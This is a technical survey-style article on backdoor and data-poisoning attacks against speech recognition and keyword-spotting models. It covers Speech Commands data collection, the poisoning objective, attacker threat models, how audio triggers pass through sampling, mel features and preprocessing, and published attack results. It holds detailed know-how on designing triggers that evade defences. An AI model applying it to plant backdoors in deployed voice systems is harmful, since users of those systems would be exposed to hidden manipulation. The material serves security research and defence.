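# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on speech recognition and keyword spotting, and where assumptions from image attacks fail

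## How keyword spotters are trained, and how their training data can be poisoned

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers and used triggers such as a few bright pixels or a sticker on a road sign. Researchers who later turned to speech adopted much of this work. This seemed natural because many speech models take in a spectrogram instead of raw sound. A spectrogram is a grid showing how much energy a sound has at each frequency in each short stretch of time, and it looks like a picture. But sound differs from pictures in ways that matter to an attacker, and it is not obvious which findings about images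 also hold for speech.

Much of the speech research concerns keyword spotting, which means classifying a short clip, usually one second long, as one of a fixed set of spoken words. Phones use keyword spotters to listen for phrases such as "Hey Siri". In *Speech Commands*, Warden (2018) explains that a small model does this on the device because sending every sound in a room to a server would cost too much and invade people's privacy. The device contacts the server only after it detects the phrase. The model has to run all day on little power, and most of the audio it receives is silence, noise or unrelated speech.

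### From a spoken "stop" to a labelled file

Warden, then at Google, built the Speech Commands dataset so that people could train keyword spotters and compare them on the same data. Researchers have used it heavily to study backdoors in speech models.

Warden wanted recordings made with ordinary microphones in ordinary rooms, and asked only that volunteers sit alone with the door closed, for privacy. A volunteer who has seen an appeal on social media opens a web page on a laptop or an Android phone, agrees to the terms and presses a record button. The page shows the word "stop" for 1.5 seconds and records during that time. After a one-second pause, it shows another word, in random order. The volunteer records 135 clips in about six minutes, five of them "stop", then reviews and uploads them in a compressed format.

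Most of the cleaning was automatic. Warden deleted files too small to contain much sound and converted the rest to uncompressed audio at 16 kHz (16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second). He then dropped clips that were too quiet and cut the rest down to their loudest one-second stretch, which tends to put the word in the middle. Finally, a single paid worker listened to each clip and typed the word. Warden kept a clip of "stop", for example, only if the worker typed "stop". The clip then went into a folder named "stop", and the folder name is the label.

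The first version of the dataset, from August 2017, held 64,727 clips of 30 words from 1,881 speakers. The second, from 2018, holds 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers, and 3,872 of the clips are "stop". The vocabulary includes the ten digits, ten short commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go") and words that a good model should ignore, such as "tree", which Warden picked because it sounds like one of the targets. A fixed rule based on the file name assigns each clip to training, validation or testing, so each clip stays in the same group across releases. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) reports a typical split of version 2, with 84,843 clips for training, 9,981 for validation and 11,005 for testing. Warden's standard test has equal numbers of clips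 for each of twelve labels: the ten commands, "unknown word" and "silence". His baseline model classified 88.2 per cent of the clips correctly.

During training, the model receives a clip, either as a waveform or as a spectrogram, and gives each label a probability. A loss function computes a penalty, which is large when the correct label got a low probability. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the total penalty over all clips. This process can closely resemble image classification. In an early project, *Speech Recognition: Keyword Spotting Through Image Recognition*, Krishna Gouda, Kanetkar and colleagues (2018) turned clips of 16,000 numbers each into greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels.

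### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker puts a trigger into some of the clips and arranges for them to carry the label that the trigger should later produce. The model then minimises two losses at once. In a form close to the one that Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give in their survey:

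$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\;\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{x\,\in\,D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, $x$ is a clip and $y$ is its true label. $T(x)$ is the same clip with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target label, the output the attacker wants. The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second trains the model to output $y_t$ whenever the trigger is present. The attacker only has to alter the files, because the victim's own training program adds up the loss over every file it finds, and the poisoned files contribute the second sum.

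A small example shows why a few poisoned files can be enough. Suppose a training set has 20,000 clips, 2,000 for each of ten words. This is a realistic size. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) kept 22,384 clips of ten words from Speech Commands and counted 1,000 poisoned clips as 5 per cent, which implies about 20,000 clips for training. An attacker who poisons 1 per cent alters 200 files. If the target label is "go", the attacker takes 200 clips of other words, mixes in a trigger sound and labels them "go".

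Suppose the model already recognises words well and gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of the 19,800 clean clips. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.05 per clean clip and about 1,016 for all of them. While the model ignores the trigger, it classifies the poisoned clips by the word in them and gives "go" a probability of perhaps 0.01. The loss is then 4.6 on each poisoned clip and 921 on all 200, so one per cent of the files accounts for almost half of the total loss. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical of a model that has learned its clean data well. Learning the trigger removes the excess with little increase in loss elsewhere, since no clean clip contradicts the new rule.

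This was dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to clips that really are "go", so every label stays correct. The same arithmetic suggests why this is harder. A model that already recognises the word gives "go" a probability near 0.95 on the triggered clips too, so 200 of them add only about 10 to the total loss and do almost nothing to make the model learn the trigger. The attacker also has fewer clips to alter, because only 2,000 of the 20,000 are "go". Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) say in *Going in Style* that dirty-label poisoning makes stronger backdoors with fewer altered examples, and that clean-label poisoning is the more realistic threat.

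Human review can catch poisoned clips whose labels are wrong. Volunteers check the recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's crowdsourced speech collection, against their transcripts and easily notice a mismatch. Warden's check works the same way. A worker who hears "stop" in a clip filed under "go" types "stop", and the clip is removed, while a true "go" with an odd noise in the background passes. Published experiments usually bypass this review because the experimenters download the finished dataset and alter clips that have already passed every check. Their dirty-label results therefore apply to an attacker who can alter the files after review, or to a dataset that nobody reviews.

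### Measures of success

Nearly every experiment uses three measures. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines them in what has become the standard form. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and a successful attacker keeps it close to what it would have been without the attack.

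The definitions don't specify whether poisoned clips replace clean ones or are added to an intact dataset, and experimenters do both. With 20,000 clean clips and 200 poisoned ones, the difference hardly matters, since the poisoned share is 1 per cent with replacement and 0.99 per cent with addition. With 2,000 poisoned clips, the shares are 10 per cent and 9.1 per cent.

The attack success rate can be above zero even for a model with no backdoor. If the test includes triggered clips of the target word itself, a clean model that classifies them correctly raises the rate. With ten equally common words, a flawless clean model would show a success rate of 10 per cent. A trigger can also disrupt a clip so much that any model misclassifies it, poisoned or not. Researchers can measure both effects by also training clean models and testing them on the same triggered clips. Koffas and colleagues did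 this with 12 clean models alongside 432 poisoned ones, and repeated each configuration four times because results vary between training runs. None of the three numbers measures whether a person would notice the trigger, which requires a separate test with listeners.

### Who can tamper, and with what

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by whether the attacker controls the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs at test time. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in its taxonomy that need control of both training data and test data. An attacker targeting a speech system must therefore tamper with the training set and then, perhaps months later, get the trigger into a live recording.

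How much an attacker can do during the first of these steps varies greatly. A data-only attacker can alter some training examples but does not control training. They don't know which model the victim will train or how, so they have to pick a trigger that works regardless of either. Crowdsourcing gives this kind of access, and Xin and colleagues describe malicious participants who upload altered recordings. Koffas and colleagues assume the same limits on the attacker.

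Crowdsourcing gives an attacker only limited access to the training data. In Warden's collection, each volunteer contributed five clips of "stop" before a browser cookie blocked a second round, so 200 poisoned clips of the word would have taken 40 people. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) argues that lack of access also greatly complicates backdoor attacks in practice on speaker verification, the task of checking who is talking. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset, or a doctored copy of one, has no such limit on how many clips they can poison.

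A training-controlling attacker runs the training and can adjust the trigger and the model together. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ordinary arrangements that give an attacker this control. In one, a user without enough computers sends the training data and a description of the network to an outside trainer, who returns the finished weights. The trainer can add examples, change the learning algorithm's settings or write weights by hand. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of examples is high enough, and a backdoored model passes because those examples don't contain the trigger.

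In the other arrangement, a user downloads a trained network from a public collection and retrains part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by retraining a backdoored US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean images and 61.6 per cent of images with the trigger. When they multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before retraining, which requires control of the original model, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on triggered images and 68.3 per cent on clean ones.

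An attacker who controls training can do everything that an attacker who controls only the data can do, and more. An attack that depends on tuning the model to the trigger therefore provides little evidence about how dangerous a poisoned recording in a crowdsourced collection is.

### BadNets, and what carried over to sound

Most later work on backdoors descends from *BadNets*. Its simplest experiment used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, the same format Krishna Gouda and colleagues used for their spectrograms. Gu and colleagues lit a single pixel in the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels. They chose that corner because it is always dark in the original images, so the trigger could never occur by accident. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case the backdoored network misread at least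 99.9 per cent of triggered digits as intended, and its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above normal. They also found filters in the network's first layer that only detected the trigger. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10 per cent of the training set. In some cases, though, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned data, which an attacker who controlled only the data could not have done.

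They then tested road signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a network without the backdoor, at 87.1 per cent against 90.0 in the worst case, which was the bomb. But with that trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. The team also tried a physical trigger, sticking a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office. In a single photograph of it, the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

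Some of the first attacks on speech copied this recipe closely. Xin and colleagues report that one group stamped a pattern made for images directly onto the spectrogram. They object that such a trigger is difficult to use once the model is running, because the attacker has to supply a sound. This objection applies to one design, but the image work rests on several assumptions that may or may not hold for sound, of which five matter most.

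1. The trigger replaces a patch at a place that the attacker controls. In *BadNets* the bright pixel overwrites a dark one, always in the same corner. Koffas and colleagues point out that a fixed audio trigger works differently: it is a sound superimposed on the recording, so the speech underneath remains. Its position in time is also less secure than a corner of a picture. Warden's trimming tool, for example, keeps the loudest second of each recording, and so it can shift a trigger or cut it off.

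2. A numerically small change goes unnoticed. *BadNets* did not need this, because anyone can see a Post-it note. It entered with later attacks that aimed at invisible triggers, and with the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so as to fool an honest model. Wen and colleagues define an adversarial change to audio as one whose size stays below a fixed bound, and they require that people cannot tell the altered recording from the original. Whether a bound on the numbers secures that for human ears is a question for listening tests.

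3. The model receives what the attacker edited. This is nearly true when an attacker alters an image file and the network reads the same file. A recording for Speech Commands went through compression, conversion to 16 kHz and trimming before anyone trained on it, and most models then reduce the clip further, to a spectrogram or something more compact. A trigger that an attacker plays aloud also has to cross a room and enter a microphone. At each of these steps part of it can disappear.

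4. One label covers the whole input. A picture of a stop sign has one label, and so does a one-second clip, because Warden restricted his collection to single words in clips of that length. Live audio has no such boundaries. The gap is large even without an attacker: the baseline model that scored 88.2 per cent on separate clips identified only 46 per cent of the words correctly in a continuous stream. Systems that transcribe whole sentences depart further from the assumption, since their output is a string of words and the attacker has to decide which of them to change.

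5. Defences can look for a small pattern that is the same in every input. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) calls a trigger of this kind sample-agnostic. If one pattern turns every input into the target label, a defender can search for it, reconstruct it or filter it out. Abbasi and colleagues find that many classical defences for images work against reusable patches and struggle when the trigger changes from input to input. A shift in a speaker's pitch is a trigger with no patch to find, and it sounds different on every voice. Few defenders have started from sound at all: *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in defences built for speech recognition, which leaves many speech models dependent on methods that their inventors designed for pictures.

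## Signal analysis: what happens to a trigger between the microphone and the model

Before a keyword spotter classifies a clip, software measures the sound wave, cuts it into short pieces, works out which frequencies each piece contains and condenses the result. Every step changes a trigger, and most of the changes can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Finding out whether a model will learn what remains of the trigger requires a poisoning experiment, and researchers have run such experiments for only some of the effects below.

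### Sampling

Speech Commands clips contain 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which here means 8 kHz. A higher tone doesn't simply vanish. For a 21 kHz tone, the $n$th sample is

$$\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{21000}{16000}\,n\right)=\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{5000}{16000}\,n+2\pi n\right)=\sin\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{5000}{16000}\,n\right)$$

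so the samples are exactly those of a 5 kHz tone. Engineers call this aliasing. Recorders and conversion programs normally prevent it with an anti-alias filter, which removes everything above the limit beforehand. At 16 kHz, then, a 21 kHz trigger either disappears or turns into a 5 kHz tone that people can easily hear.

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone as the trigger because people can't hear it. They converted the Speech Commands clips from 16 to 44.1 kHz so that the clips could contain the tone. They acknowledge that at sampling rates below 42 kHz the attack would need a different threat model, in which the attacker modifies the whole training set. The converted clips still contain nothing above 8 kHz, so the tone is the only sound in that range. A product that records at 16 kHz with a working anti-aliasing filter never captures the tone. If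 the filter is missing for both the training files and the live audio, a model could in principle learn the tone's 5 kHz alias instead.

### Frames, and why sounds add

Xin and colleagues list the steps that usually follow. The first is pre-emphasis, which subtracts most of the previous sample from each sample. With the common factor of 0.97, it weakens a 200 Hz component by about 22 decibels and strengthens a 4 kHz component by about 3. (Decibels, or dB, express ratios, with 20 dB being a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 dB a factor of two.) Speech and trigger at the same frequency change by the same amount, so their relative levels stay the same.

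The software then cuts the recording into overlapping frames. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, put the usual length at 10 to 30 ms. With 25 ms frames starting every 10 ms, each frame has 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the last, so a one-second clip gives

$$1+\left\lfloor\frac{16000-400}{160}\right\rfloor=98\ \text{frames.}$$

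A 20 ms trigger overlaps every frame that starts between 25 ms before the trigger begins and the moment it ends. Four or five frames start within that 45 ms span, and at most one of them contains the whole trigger. The trigger therefore overlaps about 5 per cent of the frames.

Next, the software multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that fades the frame out at both ends, and applies a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency:

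$$X_f(k)=\left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n)\,x_f(n)\,e^{-j2\pi nk/N}\right|$$

Here $x_f$ is the frame, $w$ is the window, $N$ is 400 and $k$ indexes the frequency bins, which are 40 Hz apart. Each frame produces one column of the spectrogram.

A microphone adds up all the sounds that reach it, and so does the sum in this formula. If speech contributes $S$ to a bin and the trigger contributes $T$, the bin's magnitude is

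$$|S+T|=\sqrt{|S|^2+|T|^2+2|S||T|\cos\varphi}$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase difference, meaning how far apart the two waves are in their cycles. Suppose the trigger has a tenth of the speech's amplitude. The total lies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the speech alone, a change of less than 1 dB. Now take a bin where the recording is 40 dB quieter, at a hundredth of that amplitude, and let the trigger be as strong as before. The trigger is ten times as strong as everything else in the bin and raises it by 19 to 21 dB. The same quiet sound is almost invisible under a vowel and obvious in a gap.

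*The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes sounds as transparent, meaning that one sound doesn't hide another. An image patch hides the pixels beneath it, so it looks the same in every poisoned picture. An additive audio trigger has the same waveform in every poisoned clip, but it changes the features by a different amount in each, depending on what the speaker was saying at that moment.

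Many published triggers are much louder than a tenth of the speech level. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) reports tests with clicks between 3 dB below and 3 dB above the speech level. A trigger as strong as the speech in a frequency bin can raise that bin by up to 6 dB, or cancel it entirely if the two waves are exactly out of phase.

Experiments give some support to the idea that a trigger works best in gaps in the speech. With the smaller of their two convolutional networks (networks that scan a grid with small filters), Koffas and colleagues found that a short tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, where the word usually is. Masking within a bin can't be the reason, because the tone was at 21 kHz and their clips had no speech at that frequency. The next processing steps mix bands, which may explain the result, or the network may have learned that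 speech usually occurs in the middle of the clip.

### Mel bands, logarithms and the cosine transform

The software now groups the frequency bins into bands that match human hearing, which distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones. The usual formula for the mel scale is

$$m(f)=2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

Triangular filters, evenly spaced on this scale, each add up the energy of the bins they cover. With 40 bands up to 8 kHz, the band around 200 Hz covers about three bins and the band around 7 kHz about 24, so a narrow trigger changes the energy of a high-frequency band less. If every bin in a band holds the same power and a trigger doubles the power of the central one, the low band rises by about 2.3 dB and the high band by only 0.35 dB.

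The logarithm comes next. It turns a multiplication of the energy into an addition, so a sound that is twice as loud shifts every band by the same amount. It also makes quiet bands count as much as loud ones, which is why the 20 dB change in a gap is so conspicuous. Stopping here gives log-mel features. For MFCCs, a cosine transform of the band values follows:

$$c_n=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log E_m\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n\left(m-\tfrac12\right)}{M}\right)$$

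Here $E_m$ is the energy in band $m$ and $M$ is the number of bands. If a trigger raises a single band $b$ by $\delta$, coefficient $n$ changes by $\delta\cos\!\big(\pi n(b-\tfrac12)/M\big)$. A change in one band therefore spreads over all the coefficients, except any for which the cosine happens to be zero.

The 21 kHz tone is an extreme example. If 40 mel bands reach up to 22.05 kHz, the tone falls only in the highest band. After the cosine transform, it changes each of the first 13 coefficients by 89 to 100 per cent of $\delta$, with alternating signs. A horizontal line near the top of the spectrogram therefore becomes stripes that fill the height of the MFCC grid.

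Many systems keep only about 13 MFCCs. Measured by squared size, about a third of a change in a middle frequency band survives this cut, and nearly three fifths of a change in the highest or lowest band. Thinking of a trigger as a small local patch will mislead an attacker or defender working with MFCCs, because a change confined to a few frequency bands spreads across many coefficients, and the reverse is also true.

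### Phase gets through after all

Taking the absolute value in the Fourier step discards phase. Starting a recording a tenth of a millisecond later changes all the phases but hardly affects the magnitudes. A trigger made purely of phase changes may therefore be unable to reach a model that takes magnitudes as input.

*GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a phase change alone can trigger a backdoor in speaker identification, the task of deciding which of a known set of people is talking. Its trigger is an all-pass filter, which delays some frequencies more than others but leaves the strength of each unchanged. The attack applied this filter to 5 per cent of the training recordings and changed their labels. It succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time on both datasets for all three networks tested, two of which read spectral features and one the waveform. A further test used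 1,000 recordings and one of the spectral-feature networks to separate the filter's possible effects on phase and magnitude. The network identified recordings with only the phase change as the target speaker 99.8 per cent of the time, and recordings with only the magnitude change 0.3 per cent of the time, about the same as clean recordings.

The length of a frame probably explains this. The published filter settings imply that energy near 4 kHz comes out almost 12 ms later than energy at low frequencies. This delay is longer than the usual 10 ms step between frames, so the spectrogram rows near 4 kHz shift about one column to the right of the others. Taking magnitudes discards the phase within each frame, but a delay that moves energy from one frame into the next changes the magnitudes. Xiong and colleagues measured that the phase change activates the backdoor, but the explanation here of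 how it reaches the features is inferred from their filter settings.

### Time and frequency are different kinds of axis

A stop sign means the same thing wherever it appears in a photograph. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that in a spectrogram, a pattern moved along the time axis is still the same sound, but one moved far along the frequency axis can become a different sound. Enlarging a pattern in a spectrogram makes the sound last longer and cover a wider range of frequencies, whereas enlarging an object in a picture only makes it look closer.

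When a voice rises in pitch, its pattern on a spectrogram with a linear frequency scale stretches as well as moving upwards. A voice at 100 Hz also has energy at harmonics of 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on. If the speaker raises the pitch by 20%, the lowest component moves by 20 Hz and the tenth by 200 Hz. Wyse (2017), in *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, notes that a logarithmic frequency scale may partly fix this, but that the energy of a single sound is still spread over separate parts of the frequency axis. In an image, the parts of an object are usually next to each other.

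The results for the all-pass trigger show this difference. Shifting the recordings by 80 ms left the attack success rate at 99.8 per cent. Moving the centre of the filter from 4 kHz to 3.5 or 4.5 kHz at test time cut it from 98.7 per cent to 0.9 and 1.5 per cent respectively. By the same calculation as before, a filter that is 500 Hz off delays the original band by less than 3 ms instead of 12 ms, so little of the learned pattern remains. The comparison isn't quite even, because the time shift moved speech and trigger together, and a trigger that arrives early or late relative to the word is a harder test.

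### Preprocessing as a filter on triggers

Most systems also clean up or standardise the audio at some point. The table shows how several of these operations affected backdoored models. The figures from Xiong and colleagues are for the all-pass trigger on read English speech. The others come from *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker controls training and uses a very quiet trigger against a spoken-digit recogniser.

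| Operation | Tested by | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) | Attack success rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 8 kHz, spectral network (ECAPA-TDNN) | Xiong and colleagues | 98.9 → 10.3 | 99.7 → 91.8 |
| Resampling to 8 kHz, waveform network (RawNet3) | Xiong and colleagues | 99.3 → 55.6 | 94.9 → 96.7 |
| Removing everything above 3.4 kHz, ECAPA-TDNN | Xiong and colleagues | 98.9 → 13.6 | 99.7 → 98.9 |
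| Removing everything above 3.4 kHz, RawNet3 | Xiong and colleagues | 99.3 → 94.1 | 94.9 → 98.2 |
| Lowering the volume by a fifth, ECAPA-TDNN | Xiong and colleagues | 98.9 → 98.7 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| Adding noise 5 dB below the speech, ECAPA-TDNN | Xiong and colleagues | 98.9 → 45.8 | 99.7 → 98.2 |
| Rounding samples from 16 bits to 8 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.0 → 96.1 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
| Replacing each sample by the median of three | Zhang and colleagues | 97.0 → 95.7 | 98.9 → 96.8 |

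**Resampling and low-pass filtering.** The attack success rate barely fell after these two operations, and for the waveform network it rose. This is strange because the all-pass trigger acts mainly around 4 kHz, and cutting off everything above 3.4 kHz should remove most of it. Perhaps the networks also learned the weaker delays at lower frequencies. Or perhaps they assign almost any recording with an anomaly around 4 kHz to the target speaker, in which case the missing band would itself act as a trigger. The collapse in clean accuracy for the spectral network fits either explanation, since a network that was never trained on filtered speech would do badly anyway. Deciding between them would require the number of clean recordings assigned to the target speaker after filtering, which Xiong and colleagues do not report.

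Rounding to 8 bits is a crude form of compression, and the result is hard to reconcile with the trigger's reported loudness, which Zhang and colleagues put at 58.7 dB below the environmental noise. The rounding adds its own noise about 50 dB below the loudest tone the format can hold, so the trigger should be quieter than that noise too. Either the network detects a pattern well below the rounding noise, or the loudness figure doesn't describe the signal they tested.

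Formats such as MP3 save space by dropping or storing less precisely the sounds that people would not notice behind louder ones, so they may well remove a trigger designed to go unnoticed. This is an inference from how these formats work, and the effect will vary with the format and its setting. Compression can also help an attacker. Xiong and colleagues cite an attack that uses the traces of compression as the trigger.

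**Mean normalisation.** Some systems subtract from each band, or each MFCC, its average over the recording. The aim is to cancel the character of the microphone. A microphone acts as a fixed filter, which multiplies each frequency by a constant $H$, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into a constant shift:

$$\log|S\,H|^2=\log|S|^2+\log|H|^2$$

Subtracting the average removes the last term. This step therefore removes a trigger that is a fixed change of tone, such as a treble boost, if the filter's response is short compared with a frame. An echo that outlasts a frame partly survives.

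A steady tone also survives mean normalisation, because it adds to the speech instead of multiplying it. Suppose the tone raises a band by 20 dB in the half of the frames that are quiet and changes nothing in the half that contain speech. The average rises by 10 dB, so subtracting it leaves the quiet frames 10 dB higher and the speech frames 10 dB lower than they would be without the tone. The tone is still detectable from the contrast between them. All of this comes from calculation, and the experiments in the table don't isolate mean normalisation.

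**Noise suppression.** A typical noise suppressor estimates the background from the quiet parts of a recording and turns down the spectrogram cells where background dominates, which are also the cells where an additive trigger has its largest effect. A trigger hidden under speech passes through, but it changes the features there by less than 1 dB. Noise suppression should therefore weaken quiet, steady triggers most. It should have less effect on a short click, which ends before the suppressor can treat it as background, and the least effect on a change to the voice itself. These are predictions from how suppressors work, and one trained on examples may behave differently.

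Silence trimming removes everything but speech, so it also removes any trigger that sounds before or after the word. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) tested this on Whisper, a model that transcribes whole sentences, with environmental sounds planted as triggers. Filtering the input with a voice activity detector, which separates speech from other sound, weakened the attack by an amount that depended on the type of trigger and the test conditions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) points out that triggers made from properties of the speech itself survive such filters.

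**Padding.** Networks usually need inputs of equal length, so software often pads short clips with zeros. Most experimenters avoid padding by discarding short clips. Koffas and colleagues kept 58,252 of the roughly 64,700 clips in the first release of Speech Commands, dropping about one in ten.

Padding a clip with zeros adds frames that have no energy, whereas a real room always has some noise. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, programs substitute a very small number, which puts the padded columns of the features far below anything a microphone would record. A trigger that extends into the padding stands out clearly there. In live use, the software adds the padding after the recording ends, so no trigger can reach it. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut their trigger to the length of each clip.

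Padding can also be the trigger. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, padded the ends of recordings with 600 samples (about 38 ms, enough to fill one or two whole frames), either of zeros or of sound copied from the same recording. With 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 98 per cent on two speaker-recognition networks. Xiong and colleagues repeated the attack with 5 per cent poisoning and kept each recording at its original length. Their success rate was only 26 to 83 per cent, depending on the network and the dataset. Ye and colleagues had found that the poisoning rate made little difference beyond a certain point, so the handling of length may explain more of the gap than the lower poisoning rate does. A padding trigger therefore depends on how the victim's software handles recording length, which an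 attacker who controls only the training data can't see.

**Augmentation.** Many training programs randomly alter clips to make the model more robust, for instance by shifting them in time, adding noise or blanking out a few frames. They alter poisoned clips too, which could weaken or strengthen the backdoor. Blanking rarely removes a short trigger. If the program blanks ten neighbouring frames out of 98, only 6 of the 89 possible positions completely cover a five-frame trigger. Random shifts may even help the attacker, because they place the trigger at many different times in the training clips.

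Augmentation that resembles the trigger should weaken a backdoor considerably. The attack relies on no clean clip contradicting the rule that the trigger means "go". If the victim randomly pads clean clips and keeps their true labels, those clips contradict a padding trigger on every pass through the data. Bartolini and colleagues padded the recordings in their own dataset by random amounts so that the model would not learn from their duration. Experiments that train with and without ordinary augmentation are needed to measure how much it weakens a backdoor in practice.

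### Pictures that no sound can produce

If an attacker draws a trigger onto a spectrogram as if it were an image, the result is usually not the spectrogram of any sound.

An attacker who draws a trigger on a spectrogram may not be able to produce a sound with that spectrogram, because the frames overlap. The 98 frames of a one-second clip cover 15,920 samples, but each frame yields 400 numbers if the phases are included, which makes 39,200 in all. Every sample in the middle of the clip appears in two or three frames, and those frames must give the same value for it. Grids that meet this condition are called consistent, and they form only a subspace of all possible grids. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains that turning a grid back into sound discards whatever lies outside this subspace, so the sound made from an inconsistent grid has a different spectrogram from the one the attacker drew. *Adversarial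 Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019) warns that a grid can look correct and still be far from that of any real signal.

Even without the phases, the magnitudes make 19,698 numbers, still more than the number of samples, and *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) notes that a grid of magnitudes can also be inconsistent. To make a sound from one, the attacker must also estimate the missing phases. Mel features restrict edits less, because forty bands in 98 frames make only 3,920 numbers. Counting alone therefore no longer rules out an edit, but the overlap between frames and between bands still limits how sharply neighbouring cells can differ.

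The nearest equivalent in sound to the single bright pixel of *BadNets* would be energy in one frame and one frequency bin, but no sound trigger can be that compact. A 1 ms click, which is about as short as a sound can usefully be, falls into two or three frames and spreads over nearly all frequencies. A tone confined to one or two bins has to last for several frames.

### When the spectrogram really is an image

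There is also a good argument that assumptions from image attacks carry over to speech, because the network receives only the computed features, not the sound itself. *Creating Audio Trigger Poison Samples with ART*, a tutorial for a software toolbox that tests attacks on machine learning, gives a typical example. Its program computes a spectrogram of 124 by 129 cells, shrinks it to 32 by 32 and passes it to a small convolutional network of the kind used for pictures. *SPBA* (2025) argues that speech classifiers are as open to backdoors as image classifiers because the two often share architectures and training methods. *Pmeta-TLA* describes triggers that disturb the signal as mostly imitations of image attacks.

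Convolutional networks also suit spectrograms better than the differences between the axes might suggest. *Music Classification* (2021) points out that these networks exploit local patterns and tolerate shifts, both useful in a spectrogram. It also reports that a network redesigned to account for harmonics performed only about as well as ordinary ones. When Wyse used a network trained on photographs to transfer the style of one sound to another, it combined the visual patterns of the two spectrograms, but the resulting sounds were much less convincing than the equivalent pictures.

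If an attacker can write directly into the features, an image attack should carry over almost unchanged. Poisoned feature grids enter the training loss in the same way as poisoned photographs, and the loss doesn't require a grid to be consistent. An attacker who controls training has this access, and so does anyone who publishes a dataset as precomputed features instead of recordings. Activating the backdoor later is harder. An attacker who can alter the features inside the victim's device could often change the model's output directly, and any other attacker has to supply a sound.

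Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They treated the spectrogram as an image and applied a second Fourier transform across both axes. This describes the image as a sum of coarse and fine textures. When they kept only 0.5 per cent of these components, taken from the finest textures, a network trained on ten words was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They then built a trigger from the textures to which a clean model reacted most strongly. They converted the result back into a waveform and mixed it into the recordings, so the networks learned a trigger that a real sound could produce. When they poisoned 5 per cent of Speech Commands clips, the attack success rate was 99.7 per cent on a convolutional network that read spectrograms and 99.9 per cent on a recurrent network that read MFCCs.

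## Dataset experiments with sounds added at a fixed place

The simplest test of an audio trigger is to mix one sound into the same part of many recordings, train a model on them and count how often the sound makes the model predict the target label. This all happens in software, so experimenters can train hundreds of models and change one property of the trigger at a time. In the experiments below, the trigger is in the same position in the test clips as in the training clips.

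### An early attack on a finished model

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) described one of the first backdoors in a speech model in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They assume an attacker who downloads a published network, alters it and republishes it. The attacker has the whole network but none of its training data. The network in their speech experiment takes spectrograms as input and recognises spoken numbers.

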